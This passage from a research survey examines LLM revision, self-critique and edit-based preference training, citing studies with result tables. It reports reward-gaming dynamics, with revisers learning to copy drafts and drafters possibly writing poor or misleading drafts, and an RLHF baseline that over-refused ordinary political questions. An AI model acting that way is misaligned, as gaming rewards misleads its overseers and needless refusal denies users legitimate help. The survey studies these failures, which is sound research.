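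SLHF's prompt "Improve the previous answer!" also implies that the draft needs changing, which could be a problem for an untrained model. Training can counteract this, as SRPO's reviser loss does.

Another remedy is to decide beforehand whether to revise an answer. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* does this with a small classifier that uses features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, while revising selectively produced no gain. These results are exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

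*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the model to decide whether to revise. After each answer, the model produces either a marker that ends the response or one that starts a revision. It first learns to choose between the markers by training on its own correct and incorrect answers, then learns to follow a wrong answer with a correct solution.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 33.6% of the problems in MATH-500 with ReVISE and 30.8% with the best baseline, which trained the model on its own correct answers. With a vote over five sampled answers, the scores were 37.6% and 35.6%, so extra samples didn't widen ReVISE's small lead.

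### Reaching one person's taste

Most of these tests have a correct answer. Pásztor and colleagues argue that when people want different things, a sequence of revisions may reach a particular user's favourite response sooner than repeated sampling would.

Suppose three equal groups rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB, and the user belongs to the first group. The Nash policy writes each answer a third of the time. The chance that $N$ independent draws include A is

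$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^N$$

which is 56% for two draws and 70% for three.

In SLHF without KL penalties, the drafter may start with any of the three answers. As before, the reviser replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A. The reviser therefore reaches A in one revision from B and in two from C. If all three drafts are equally likely, the user sees A within two versions 67% of the time and within three versions every time.

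This assumes that the user looks at the versions and keeps the best one. The reviser doesn't know which group the user belongs to and goes round the cycle. If the draft is A, the user's favourite, the first revision replaces it with C, their least favourite. The latest version is A only a third of the time, no matter how many revisions the user requests.

The advantage in this example comes entirely from avoiding repeats. A model that never repeated a rejected answer would also reach 67% and 100%, even if it chose at random among the rest. In the earlier population of 45%, 35% and 20%, offering A and then B already did better than SLHF's A and then C. The table adds the Nash policy and a third version:

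| Method | People who see their favourite in two versions | In three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the Nash policy | 55% | 65% |
| SLHF (A, then C, then B) | 65% | 100% |
| Most popular favourites first (A, then B, then C) | 80% | 100% |

A KL penalty weakens revision's advantage because it makes the reviser sometimes repeat the draft or pick a worse reply. With uniform reference models, a penalty of 0.1 would reduce the 67% in the symmetric example to about 62%.

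A larger problem is that the reviser sees only the latest version. Suppose some users love a fourth answer, D, which loses to each of the other three. The ideal reviser would keep cycling through A, C and B and never write D, however often those users asked for something else. It needs a record of what the user has rejected, and ideally why. Pásztor and colleagues suggest, as future work, asking users about their preferences during the conversation.

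### One to five versions

Pásztor and colleagues also tested this idea with their half-billion-parameter models. Each simulated user was one of the five HelpSteer2 reward models, so one scored answers only on helpfulness, another only on brevity, and so on. SLHF generated a draft and then up to four successive revisions, while the untrained base model generated the same number of independent answers. The simulated user picked the best answer from each side and compared the two. The table gives each trained system's win rate against the base model.

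| Versions on each side | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SLHF, average** | 73.8% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| Coherence | 77.8% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Correctness | 67.0% | 76.2% | 79.1% | 79.5% | 80.3% |
| Helpfulness | 69.2% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 79.1% |
| Brevity | 83.3% | 82.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| Simplicity | 71.4% | 66.6% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
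| **Nash baseline, average** | 72.6% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 71.9% | 71.8% |
| **RLHF baseline, average** | 59.4% | 46.4% | 40.3% | 36.6% | 33.8% |

The base model also gets more attempts in each column, so a flat row means that a system improves about as fast as the base model. The Nash baseline improved at roughly the same rate as the base model. SLHF's average advantage over the base model grew with the first revision and then slowly shrank, although Pásztor and colleagues describe its performance as scaling with computation.

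The RLHF baseline fell behind because it kept apologizing and refusing to discuss politics. Repeating the refusal gained it nothing, while the base model gave varied answers, so five of them probably included something useful. By the fifth version, the RLHF baseline won on helpfulness less than 4% of the time. A policy without variety does badly under resampling, but a better-trained RLHF policy might not have collapsed into a single response.

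More SLHF revisions helped users who cared about coherence, correctness or helpfulness, though most of the benefit came from the first one. Users who wanted short or simple answers did worse relative to the base model. This is more likely because revisions tend to add material than because the base model's five independent answers often include a short one by luck, since the Nash baseline faced the same opponent and its brevity score fell only from 85.8% to 85.2%.

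We can't tell from this experiment whether the reviser was exploring different tastes. The reviser starts writing at the second version, and it was already a better writer than the drafter, so the jump at two versions could come from that alone. Comparing the chain of revisions with several independent answers from the reviser, all based on the same draft, would separate the two effects.

The same reward model picked and scored each answer, so selection was perfect by that model's standard. A real user would have to read five answers and might choose less consistently.

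### Revise again or start again?

The main alternative to revision is parallel sampling, which means writing several independent answers and keeping one. Best-of-N sampling chooses the answer using a reward, while other methods use a majority vote, tests or another model call. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared revision with parallel sampling on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They gave five open models three, six or nine attempts and the same total token limit. Building each attempt on the last beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons. The gap was largest for Qwen3-235B on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, where it solved 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

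The token limit may explain much of this. Each attempt could use at most 4,096 tokens, which is often too few for a hard competition problem. A model that reaches the limit can continue in its next successive attempt, but an independent attempt has to start again. Consistent with this, the median lead was about 17 percentage points on the mathematics problems but only 2.5 on the science questions, which probably need less working.

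More attempts also stopped helping fairly soon. Going from six successive attempts to nine raised accuracy in six of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in six and made no difference in three.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, largely removed the problem of short attempts by allowing up to 131,072 tokens for a single answer. They also counted the cost of every call, including those that criticise or choose answers. The results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 mathematics problems were:

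| Method | Correct answers | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | 5.1 cents |
| One answer, criticised and revised if necessary | 48 | 9.6 cents |
| Three answers, majority vote | 50 | 14.4 cents |
| Three answers, the same model chooses | 52 | 17.6 cents |

Revision used less compute than generating three independent answers but also improved accuracy less, and differences this small could be due to chance. Only one of the two extra correct answers came from fixing a mistake; for the other, the first attempt had produced no answer. Qwen3-Next, the only other model that Yang and colleagues tested with revision, changed one correct mathematics answer to a wrong one and corrected none.

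Parallel sampling did better than revision on programming because the problems came with example tests. Qwen3-Next solved 76 of 100 problems with one program. Writing two programs and keeping the one that passed more tests raised this to 82, while revision left it at 76.

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that parallel sampling eventually plateaus because, once a model has solved the easy problems, each new one can take exponentially more samples. Further progress would then take more work on each answer. That seems right, but a reasoning model can do this work before it finishes its first answer. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that a separate revision has little left to fix once the first answer is allowed to be long enough.

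Translation is closer to preference learning than mathematics is, because a text can have many acceptable translations of differing quality. In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had models translate English into six languages over up to 30 rounds. After the first round, each prompt was "Please translate again for a better version." Human raters preferred Qwen3-32B's second version to its first on accuracy, fluency and style. Automatic scores improved for the first few rounds and levelled off after about five.

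Some of the early gain comes from the model seeing its whole draft when it revises. A model writes from left to right, so it translates the first sentence before it has translated the second. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this order by placing the same sentences first in some pairs and second in others. In the first round, sentences got worse translations when they came first. In the second round, the model could see its whole earlier translation, and the gap mostly disappeared. Revision can therefore improve a draft even if the model doesn't find a specific mistake. Seeing the whole draft could also help with a summary or an essay.

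Wu and colleagues also compared 30 successive translations with 30 independent ones, using an automatic metric to pick the best from each set. Human raters found the successive translations more fluent and better in style, but the independent ones more accurate. The model may attend less to the source text as earlier translations accumulate.

Showing the model only its first and latest translations, instead of the full history, improved the automatic scores and reduced repetition. On COMET, a metric that compares a translation with a human one, the best of 30 scored 83.7 with the shorter history, 83.3 with the full history and 83.5 with independent sampling. This is encouraging for SLHF, whose reviser sees only the latest version, but revising for a user also requires a record of what they have rejected.

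### What repeated revision damages

When a judge scores the revisions, its scores can keep rising while people's ratings fall. Repeated revision can also do damage that task checks, code scanners and security reviews detect without any judge of preferences.

On RefineBench, DeepSeek-R1's second answers met about 44% of the checklist points, but its third answers met only about 33%. The third answers lost more than two fifths of the points the second had met, and met fewer new ones than they lost. After its first answer, the model did about 70% less reasoning and mostly checked whether the answer was already good enough. The share of answers that met every point barely changed, so most of the losses were probably in answers that already missed some points.

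Models' own decisions to stop were also unreliable. In RefineBench, they typically stopped after the third or fourth turn, even though most of their answers still missed something. But the models that continued longer tended to score lower.

Some models also make needless revisions. In a version of the word game Codenames, where the model gives a one-word clue to help a partner find certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the problem seems limited to one model on one task.

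Revision is riskier when the model has already acted on its first attempt. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempt 160 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 78 when it worked straight through and 55 when it stopped to review its progress after every two turns. Unlike a draft, an action in an app may be impossible to undo. The reviews may also have distracted the model or used up its budget.

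The clearest evidence of cumulative harm comes from code. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) had GPT-4o revise ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed security reviews. It revised each piece ten times under four kinds of prompt, with no human edits in between. The code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the earliest rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

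The harm depended on the request:

| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Critical vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make the code more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| Improve the code in general | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

The first row is not very surprising, since new features create new places for flaws. The general request, "Please improve this code to make it better," is more relevant because it resembles SLHF's revision prompt. It gave the model no reason to add anything risky, but the revisions still introduced serious flaws.

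Shukla and colleagues also found that a 10% increase in the code's complexity was associated with about 14% more vulnerabilities. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model asked for improvements tends to add code, and each addition can introduce a flaw.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but less uniform pattern in 96 chains of GPT-4o revisions. After ten rounds, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than the original code. When the prompts explicitly asked for better security, the figure was still 28.6%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

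An automatic check after each round did not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues rejected any revision in which a code scanner found new vulnerabilities. The share of chains that lost protections the scanner couldn't recognise, such as checks on user input, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. A stricter system reduced this to 2.1%. Among other checks, it listed the important protections and rejected any revision that removed them.

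Revision can also overdo a legitimate fix. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) gives the example of a short function that looks up a file's type. After one round of revision, an attacker could still run commands by hiding them in the filename. Two more rounds fixed this by passing the filename directly to the program instead of through a command shell. But the model also put unusual filenames in quotation marks, which only a shell would remove. The program would treat the marks as part of the name, so the revised function would fail on any file with a space in its name.

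## Do criticisms and edits teach more than a preference vote?

A vote between two answers records which one a person preferred, but not why. The answers may differ in length, tone, accuracy and layout, so a model needs many votes to learn which differences mattered. An edit is more direct evidence. In the caffeine example, someone who replaces "a vitamin with caffeine in it" with the brand name shows which phrase fell short and how to fix it. The revisers in SLHF and SRPO receive no written criticism, so they have to use wins and losses to learn what to change.

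Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit supplies several kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate. Paired with the draft, it is also a preference vote, since the user preferred the edited version. The amount of editing measures roughly how far the draft was from what the user wanted.

How much this extra detail helps depends on the goal. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset with votes, scores and written comments. Votes held most of the information about people's overall preference, and scores and comments added only a little. This is probably true almost by definition, because an overall preference is close to an average of votes. The comments were more useful for explaining why annotators disagreed and how the better answer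 differed from the worse one.

### Constitutional AI

The best-known pipeline built on written criticism comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles instead, along with a few worked examples. The first stage works as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit something harmful. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
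2. An instruction based on one of the principles asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The revision advises against the hacking.
4. The model criticises and revises again, with a new principle drawn at random each time, until there are four revisions.
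5. A pretrained model then learns to produce the revisions directly from the original prompts, without seeing the drafts or criticisms. Ordinary helpful answers in the training data keep it useful.

In the next stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle, without revising either. Bai and colleagues collected about 183,000 of these choices, added about 135,000 human choices about helpfulness, and trained a preference model to predict them. The preference model gives each answer a single score, which reinforcement learning then maximises. Constitutional AI therefore uses criticism to produce examples, but a scalar reward for the final optimisation.

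The final stage, reinforcement learning, made a large difference. Crowdworkers talked to the models and compared their replies. Before this stage, the model trained on revisions was less harmful than an RLHF model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one also trained on human judgements of harm. Afterwards, it was less harmful than both. Every run of this stage started from the model trained on revisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the revisions were necessary.

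The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content, and later ones sometimes helped a little more. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Too much reinforcement learning made the model add stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### Is the criticism necessary?

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a criticism first. Criticism improved the harmlessness scores of small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated criticisms, but its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts.

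One likely reason is that the instruction to revise already specifies what to remove ("harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content"), so the criticism has little to add. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a revision improves the response even when the criticism is wrong, the criticism doesn't reliably explain what changed.

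Summaries are a harder test because the instruction can't name the fault in advance. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models on summaries, criticisms and revisions written by people. Revising with a criticism seemed to beat revising directly only when the model wrote several criticisms and used the one it rated most helpful, which takes extra computation. Writing eight direct revisions and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well, though the results were noisy. Neither kind of revision helped the smallest models much.

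Examples of mistakes can also help without any explanation. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) put worked examples containing mistakes into the prompts of several models. Leaving out the written explanations of those mistakes gave better results in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. When the task was to correct a wrong answer, accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher without the explanations. The study tested prompting on reasoning problems, so it is only indirect evidence about training on preferences.

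A score can reflect knowledge that a criticism leaves out. Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing between a model's answers: by the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw, and by the severity of the flaws it described, as judged by a person. Choosing by the model's estimates gave better answers, and the gap did not close as models got larger. A model can apparently recognise a poor answer without being able to say what is wrong with it. Training that depends on written criticism may therefore lose a judgement that a vote would capture.

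### Trained critics

A critic may be worth training even if it does little to improve revisions, because it can help people judge text. In another experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked writers to produce misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, some with the help of eight model-written criticisms. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with this help and 27% without it. The share of their criticisms that were valid was similar, at 71% with help and 73% without.

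Most of the model's criticisms were that the summary had left something out. A reviser that followed them would tend to add material, so such criticism could reinforce the drift towards longer answers that hurt SLHF's simulated users who wanted brevity.

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT to criticize code. Deciding which criticisms to reward is difficult because people may struggle to check an obscure claim about a program and may be swayed by style. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) addressed this by having contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe them. The same contractors then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could tell which criticisms had caught it. OpenAI trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF, so the critic also learned from a scalar reward.

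Contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

The cost is false alarms. Longer criticisms catch more real bugs, but they also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT's final step makes this trade-off adjustable. It searches over 28 possible criticisms and picks the one with the highest value of

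$$\text{reward} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger $\lambda$ favours criticisms that cover more of the code. CriticGPT raised fewer false or trivial problems than ChatGPT, but many more than human reviewers did. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting reviews were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented problems.

McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance is best for training. Finding out would mean collecting data and training a model for each setting, which they considered too expensive. The right balance probably depends on who reads the criticism. The contractors often deleted comments they disagreed with, but a reviser told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may break working code.

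CriticGPT also found problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had called flawless. When it raised a problem, contractors who read the criticism substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without criticisms, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and reading an objection may sway a reviewer. The result is still good evidence that a critic can show people which answers to check again.

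CriticGPT's reward measures how highly people rate a criticism. A developer who wants better revisions could instead reward a critic for how much the revision improves on the original answer. That would penalise invented faults that lead to bad changes, but something would still have to judge the revision, and the critic could score well by writing out a new answer for the reviser to copy.

### Written feedback in reinforcement learning

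Criticism is particularly useful in reinforcement learning when prompts are hard. A common approach samples a group of answers and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every answer fails, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a method called GOLF in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*. GOLF collects the failed answers to a prompt and a judge's criticism of each, then asks the model to write improved answers. If the whole group failed, a successful revision replaces one of the failures, which gives the model something to learn from. Training also rewards the model for revising well.

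The table gives average scores on conversation and writing benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the last three rows, the reward comes from comparing each answer with one written by GPT-4o.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 24.3 | 54.0 |
| Reward only | 39.9 | 67.0 |
| Reward and revisions guided by criticism (Critique-GRPO) | 40.9 | 67.0 |
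| GOLF | 50.2 | 69.3 |

Criticism on its own added one point for Llama and nothing for Qwen. GOLF did better, but it also shows the model several failed attempts at once and trains it to revise, so the criticisms may explain little of the gain. Almost half of GOLF's 9-point lead over Critique-GRPO on Llama came from one of the six scores in the average, the length-corrected AlpacaEval result.

GOLF also matched the final scores of reward-only training in less than half as many steps, which Huang and colleagues describe as a 2.2-fold gain in sample efficiency. But each step involves writing a second group of answers and reading criticisms, so the saving in computation is probably much smaller.

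### Revisions as training pairs

A simpler approach turns the draft and its revision into an ordinary preference pair, with the revision as the winner. The argument is that these two texts differ in fewer irrelevant ways than two independent answers. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, call their version CLAIR (contrastive learning from AI revisions). Llama 3 8B writes a draft, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo makes small changes to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement.

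The study compared CLAIR with three other ways of making preference pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo chose between two of Llama's own answers. In the second, GPT-4 Turbo had chosen between answers from other models, most of them weaker than Llama. The third paired Llama's draft with a fresh answer by GPT-4 Turbo, to test whether revising the draft matters or whether any text from a stronger model would do.

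For each score, the table shows how many points the trained model gained with the best of five training objectives. MixEval-Hard contains difficult questions with known answers, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two versions of it. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

| Training pairs | MixEval-Hard, June 2024 | MixEval-Hard, August 2024 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft and minimal revision (CLAIR) | +7.7 | +6.0 | +5.1 |
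| Two of the model's own answers | +4.7 | +5.4 | +7.6 |
| Two answers from other models | +2.7 | +4.8 | +2.9 |
| Draft and fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer | +2.5 | +5.1 | +7.0 |

CLAIR's advantage on MixEval-Hard is smaller than the first column suggests, because those figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen on the benchmark itself. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR led the model's own judged answers by 1.3 points on both versions. On AlpacaEval, the ordinary votes did better than CLAIR. Small revisions may teach a model to correct errors without teaching it the broader qualities that win a preference comparison.

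Training on the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers worked well only when the model imitated them. Every objective that contrasted them with the drafts lowered the June score, by 1.2 to 6.5 points. Since GPT-4 Turbo also wrote CLAIR's revisions, this supports the view that small, targeted differences are easier to learn from.

In one published example, GPT-4 Turbo edits a draft by Llama, a weaker model. The draft says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrects this to three, but also adds an unrequested line about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A model trained on this pair learns from the embellishment as well as the correction.

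An external editor may also write text that a small model can't easily learn to produce. *ReAlign* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains a lightweight reviser on preference data to improve the small model's own answers. The small model then learns from a mix of ordinary pairs and pairs that include the reviser's versions. The paper reports better results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard than strong preference-training baselines. As in ARIES, revision is useful during training even if the finished model answers only once, but here the reviser is a separate model.

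### Editing what people disliked

In CLAIR and ReAlign, a model decides what needs to change, whereas *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) leaves that decision to people. Annotators read answers by Llama 3.1 8B to questions about long documents, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version and the one before it form a training pair.

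The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 such pairs. The researchers tested several ways of using these pairs against training on ordinary votes. Judges compared the resulting models' answers, and the table shows the results as Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Elo, language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 1383 | 1355 |
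| Votes between two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Draft and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
| Draft and fully edited answer | 1612 | 1617 |
| Every step, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Every step, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The difference between 1634 and 1465 corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. The human comparison was small, with 263 judgements on 40 prompts across all the models, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 81%. The lead was clearer with the language-model judge, which made many more comparisons. Most of the benefit came from pairing the draft with the finished revision. Adding the intermediate steps made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant.

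Annotators took 455 seconds on average to mark and compare two answers, only 9% longer than comparing them without marking anything, probably because reading both carefully takes most of the time.

The experiment lacks a set of revisions that Llama wrote without human feedback. Such revisions might have produced much of the same gain. CH-Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the reasons mattered or whether highlighting alone would have been enough. They assume that each step improves the answer, although a half-edited text can be less consistent than either the draft or the final version.

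DPO training can also go wrong when the two responses in a pair are nearly identical. CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO training on the stepwise pairs sometimes break down completely. With CLAIR's pairs, DPO gained only 0.6 points on the June benchmark, compared with 7.7 for the best objective. DPO requires the gap between the winner's and loser's probabilities to grow, but this can happen even as both become less likely. When a draft and its revision share most of their words, lowering the draft's probability easily lowers the revision's too. The best objective for CLAIR avoids this by explicitly raising the winner's probability.

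### When the user makes the edit

People who use a writing assistant often correct its text anyway, so the developer can collect their edits for free. The theory behind learning from such corrections predates chatbots. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) proposed coactive learning, in which a system shows a user a result and the user returns a somewhat better one, without having to find the best answer or give a score.

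Let $U(x,y)$ be the value of answer $y$ to the user, $y_t$ the answer shown in round $t$, $\bar y_t$ the user's improved version and $y_t^*$ the best possible answer. The theory assumes that each edit closes at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the gap to the best answer:

$$U(x_t,\bar y_t)-U(x_t,y_t)\;\ge\;\alpha\,\big(U(x_t,y_t^*)-U(x_t,y_t)\big)$$

The system describes every answer by a list of numerical features, gives each feature a weight, and shows the answer with the highest weighted total. After an edit, it adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own. If $U$ is also a weighted total of these features, with true weights $w_*$, the average gap after $T$ rounds is at most

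$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ limits the size of the feature lists.

A user who keeps making partial improvements will eventually teach the system to give nearly the best answers. Four times as many edits halve the guaranteed limit on how far the system's answers fall short of the best ones. A user who closes only a tenth of that gap with each edit needs up to a hundred times as many edits as one who always supplies the best answer. Occasional mistakes by the user add to the limit in proportion to their size.

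The proof uses two facts about the learned weights. The system always shows the answer it scores highest, so the update from an edit never points in the direction of the current weights, and their length after $T$ rounds is at most $2R\sqrt{T}$. Each update also increases the inner product of the learned and true weights by exactly the edit's value to the user. This inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the edits are worth at most $2R\lVert w_*\rVert\sqrt{T}$ in total. Each gap is at most $1/\alpha$ times the value of its edit, and averaging over $T$ rounds gives the bound.

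Shivaswamy and Joachims checked the main assumption with recorded Google searches by 16 students. They treated a student's clicks as an edit that moved the clicked results to the top. Human assessors judged the new ranking better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. But reordering search results is much simpler than rewriting text, and no short list of features captures everything people care about in an essay.

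An edit shows that the user's version is better, but if the system has no feature for, say, sarcasm, it can't learn that sarcasm was the problem. Written criticism could help. *Coactive Critiquing* (2016) extends coactive learning by letting users criticise an answer, so the system can learn new features as well as feature weights.

Misra and colleagues adapt the theory to language models. Suppose a user has at least a 20% chance of editing any draft into the best answer. Under one further assumption, a single round of editing then reduces the distance between the system's answer probabilities and the ideal probabilities by at least 20%. Training the model to imitate the edited texts therefore brings it closer to the ideal, but how close depends on how thoroughly people edit. Treating each edit as a vote for the edited text over the draft avoids this limit, but it requires drafts that cover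 enough of the possible answers.

The further assumption is that if the ideal policy is twice as likely to write one answer as another, the user is also twice as likely to edit towards it as away from it. This implies the Bradley–Terry model, so it rules out preference cycles like the one in the three-group example. Coactive learning makes a similar assumption by giving each answer a single value $U$. Edits may teach a score more efficiently than votes, but these guarantees hold only when a single score is enough.

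### The editor's habits

Misra and colleagues tested how much the editor matters by using Qwen3 32B to simulate a user who edits summaries and emails written by Llama 3.1 8B to match hidden preferences, such as "question answering style". A thorough editor applied all the preferences, while a partial editor applied a random selection each time. The table shows how much a thorough user still had to edit after training, where 1 means that the number of changed words equaled the number of words in the draft.

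| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on drafts and edits | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation worked fairly well with a thorough editor and hardly at all with a partial one. DPO did better for emails, but its models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers had to trim the output. Combining the two methods cut editing of summaries by more than half even with a partial editor, but helped little for emails with the same kind of editor. A developer would therefore need to know something about how users edit before choosing a method. Misra and colleagues also tried choosing among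 the trained models during use, based on how much editing each one's output needed, and this avoided the worst results.

The results changed little when a different language model played the user at test time, but that model followed the same written preferences, and real users differ more than that. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators agreed moderately well on which of two answers was better, but hardly at all on which passages to mark. They reasonably point out that someone may agree with a complaint they didn't think to make, but the training data still depend heavily on who did the marking.

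Feedback from real conversations is also hard to use. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for users' reactions in two large collections of chatbot logs. They tested whether a model learns more from what a user said, such as a request for clarification, than from whether the user was satisfied. What users said helped on the short questions of MT-Bench, but not on the longer and more complex requests of WildBench.

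Unedited text is ambiguous too. Misra and colleagues give an answer the best possible score if the user leaves it alone, but a user may leave a fault in place because they are in a hurry or didn't notice it. If the caffeine summary had contained an invented price, a reader who fixed the wording without checking the Reddit post would have passed the price on to the next model as part of the improved version.

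## How can joint training of drafter and reviser go wrong?

Joint training can fail even if the judge never makes a mistake, because each role affects the reward the other can get. The reviser may learn to copy the draft. Depending on the reward, the drafter may learn to write poor drafts that are easy to improve, or misleading ones that are hard to improve. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a known solution or a set of tests is nearly a perfect judge.

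### Why revisers learn to copy

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method that trains one model to solve a problem and then correct its own solution. The researchers developed it after simpler methods failed. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt problems from the MATH benchmark, then told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version. Before SCoRe training, the model solved 52.6% of the problems on its first attempt and only 41.4% after revising.

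Kumar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate corrections, using wrong solutions paired with right ones. The score after revision rose to 54.2%, mainly because the model changed fewer correct answers to wrong ones; it corrected hardly any more mistakes than before. When they added examples in which a correct solution stays correct, the model stopped turning wrong answers into right ones.

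As with SRPO, learning from fixed pairs risks a mismatch with the model's own drafts. In this case, as training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of drafts but worse at correcting its own.

Reinforcement learning can use the model's current drafts, which removes the mismatch. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the correctness of the revision, drafts and revisions both improved and the gap between them didn't grow. The model quickly learned to leave many of its answers unchanged. In their explanation, the model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to correct drafts or by learning to write a correct draft and repeat it. Only learning to correct drafts helps with new problems where the draft is wrong, but it earns no extra reward in training.

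Early in training, edits tend to do harm, so the reviser can do better by copying the draft. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that redraws a chart, look at the resulting image, and revise the code. Before reinforcement learning, revision lowered the average score of charts that the first version of the code could already draw. After ordinary joint training, the model repeated its code unchanged in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of the charts.

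Rewarding the reviser for beating the draft, as SLHF does, makes copying less attractive because a copy wins only half the time. Other scoring rules can encourage copying. Formenti and colleagues describe a game in which the reviser's reward increases as the average preference of several preference models gets closer to 50–50. A copy gets exactly 50–50, so copying any draft earns the highest reward.

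### How SCoRe encourages corrections

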